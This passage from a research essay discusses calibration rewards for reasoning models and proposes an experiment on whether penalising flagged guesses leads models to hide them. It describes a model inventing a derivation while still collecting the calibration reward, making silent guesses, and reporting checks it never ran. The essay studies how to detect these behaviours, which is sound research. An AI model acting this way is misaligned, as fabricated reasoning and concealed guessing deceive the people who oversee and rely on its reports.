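When training had rewarded only right answers, having the model write about its doubts hardly improved its calibration. Rewarding accurate confidence improved calibration a great deal even without the written doubts, and combining the two worked best. On mathematics, the confidence reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

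The reward can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model samples in training, and a model that nearly always outputs 95% seldom samples a lower one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier term with a reward based on entropy.

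A calibration reward scores only the model's stated confidence in its final answer. A model could recall an answer, invent a derivation, state an accurate 60% confidence and still get the full reward. A calibration reward can therefore complement a rule for neutral steps but not replace it, although it does weaken one reason for rewarding written doubt.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the label on neutral steps and then measures honesty. A direct test would train copies of one policy on the same problems, with the same scorer for errors, and vary only how the reward treats neutral steps. One copy would earn credit for them, one would lose credit, one would get no credit, and one would learn from final answers alone. Flagged guesses, failed attempts and spare checks would need separate runs, since the editing results suggest that they carry different information.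 Average length would also have to be equal across the copies, because length pressure by itself can change what is disclosed in the reasoning.

Researchers could compare the text with the search by using problems that require a tool. In Countdown, for example, the model could test each combination with a calculator, and comparing the log with the text would show which attempts it left out and which checks it reported but never ran. Planted hints would cover influences that the log doesn't record. To identify guesses, experts could mark each decisive step as derived, openly guessed or silently guessed, without knowing which copy of the model wrote the solution. Counting words like "maybe" would not be enough. Kim and colleagues, who trained models on solutions without expressed doubt, also blocked such words while models were writing, and the models sometimes expressed the same doubt in other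 words.

The researchers would need to report accuracy and average stated confidence separately, because a copy can become overconfident without learning to bluff if its accuracy falls while its stated confidence stays the same.

If the concealment argument is right, the copy that loses credit for flagged guesses should make more silent ones. If the true shares of silent guesses were 11% and 20%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 250 guessed answers from each copy and several training runs per treatment.
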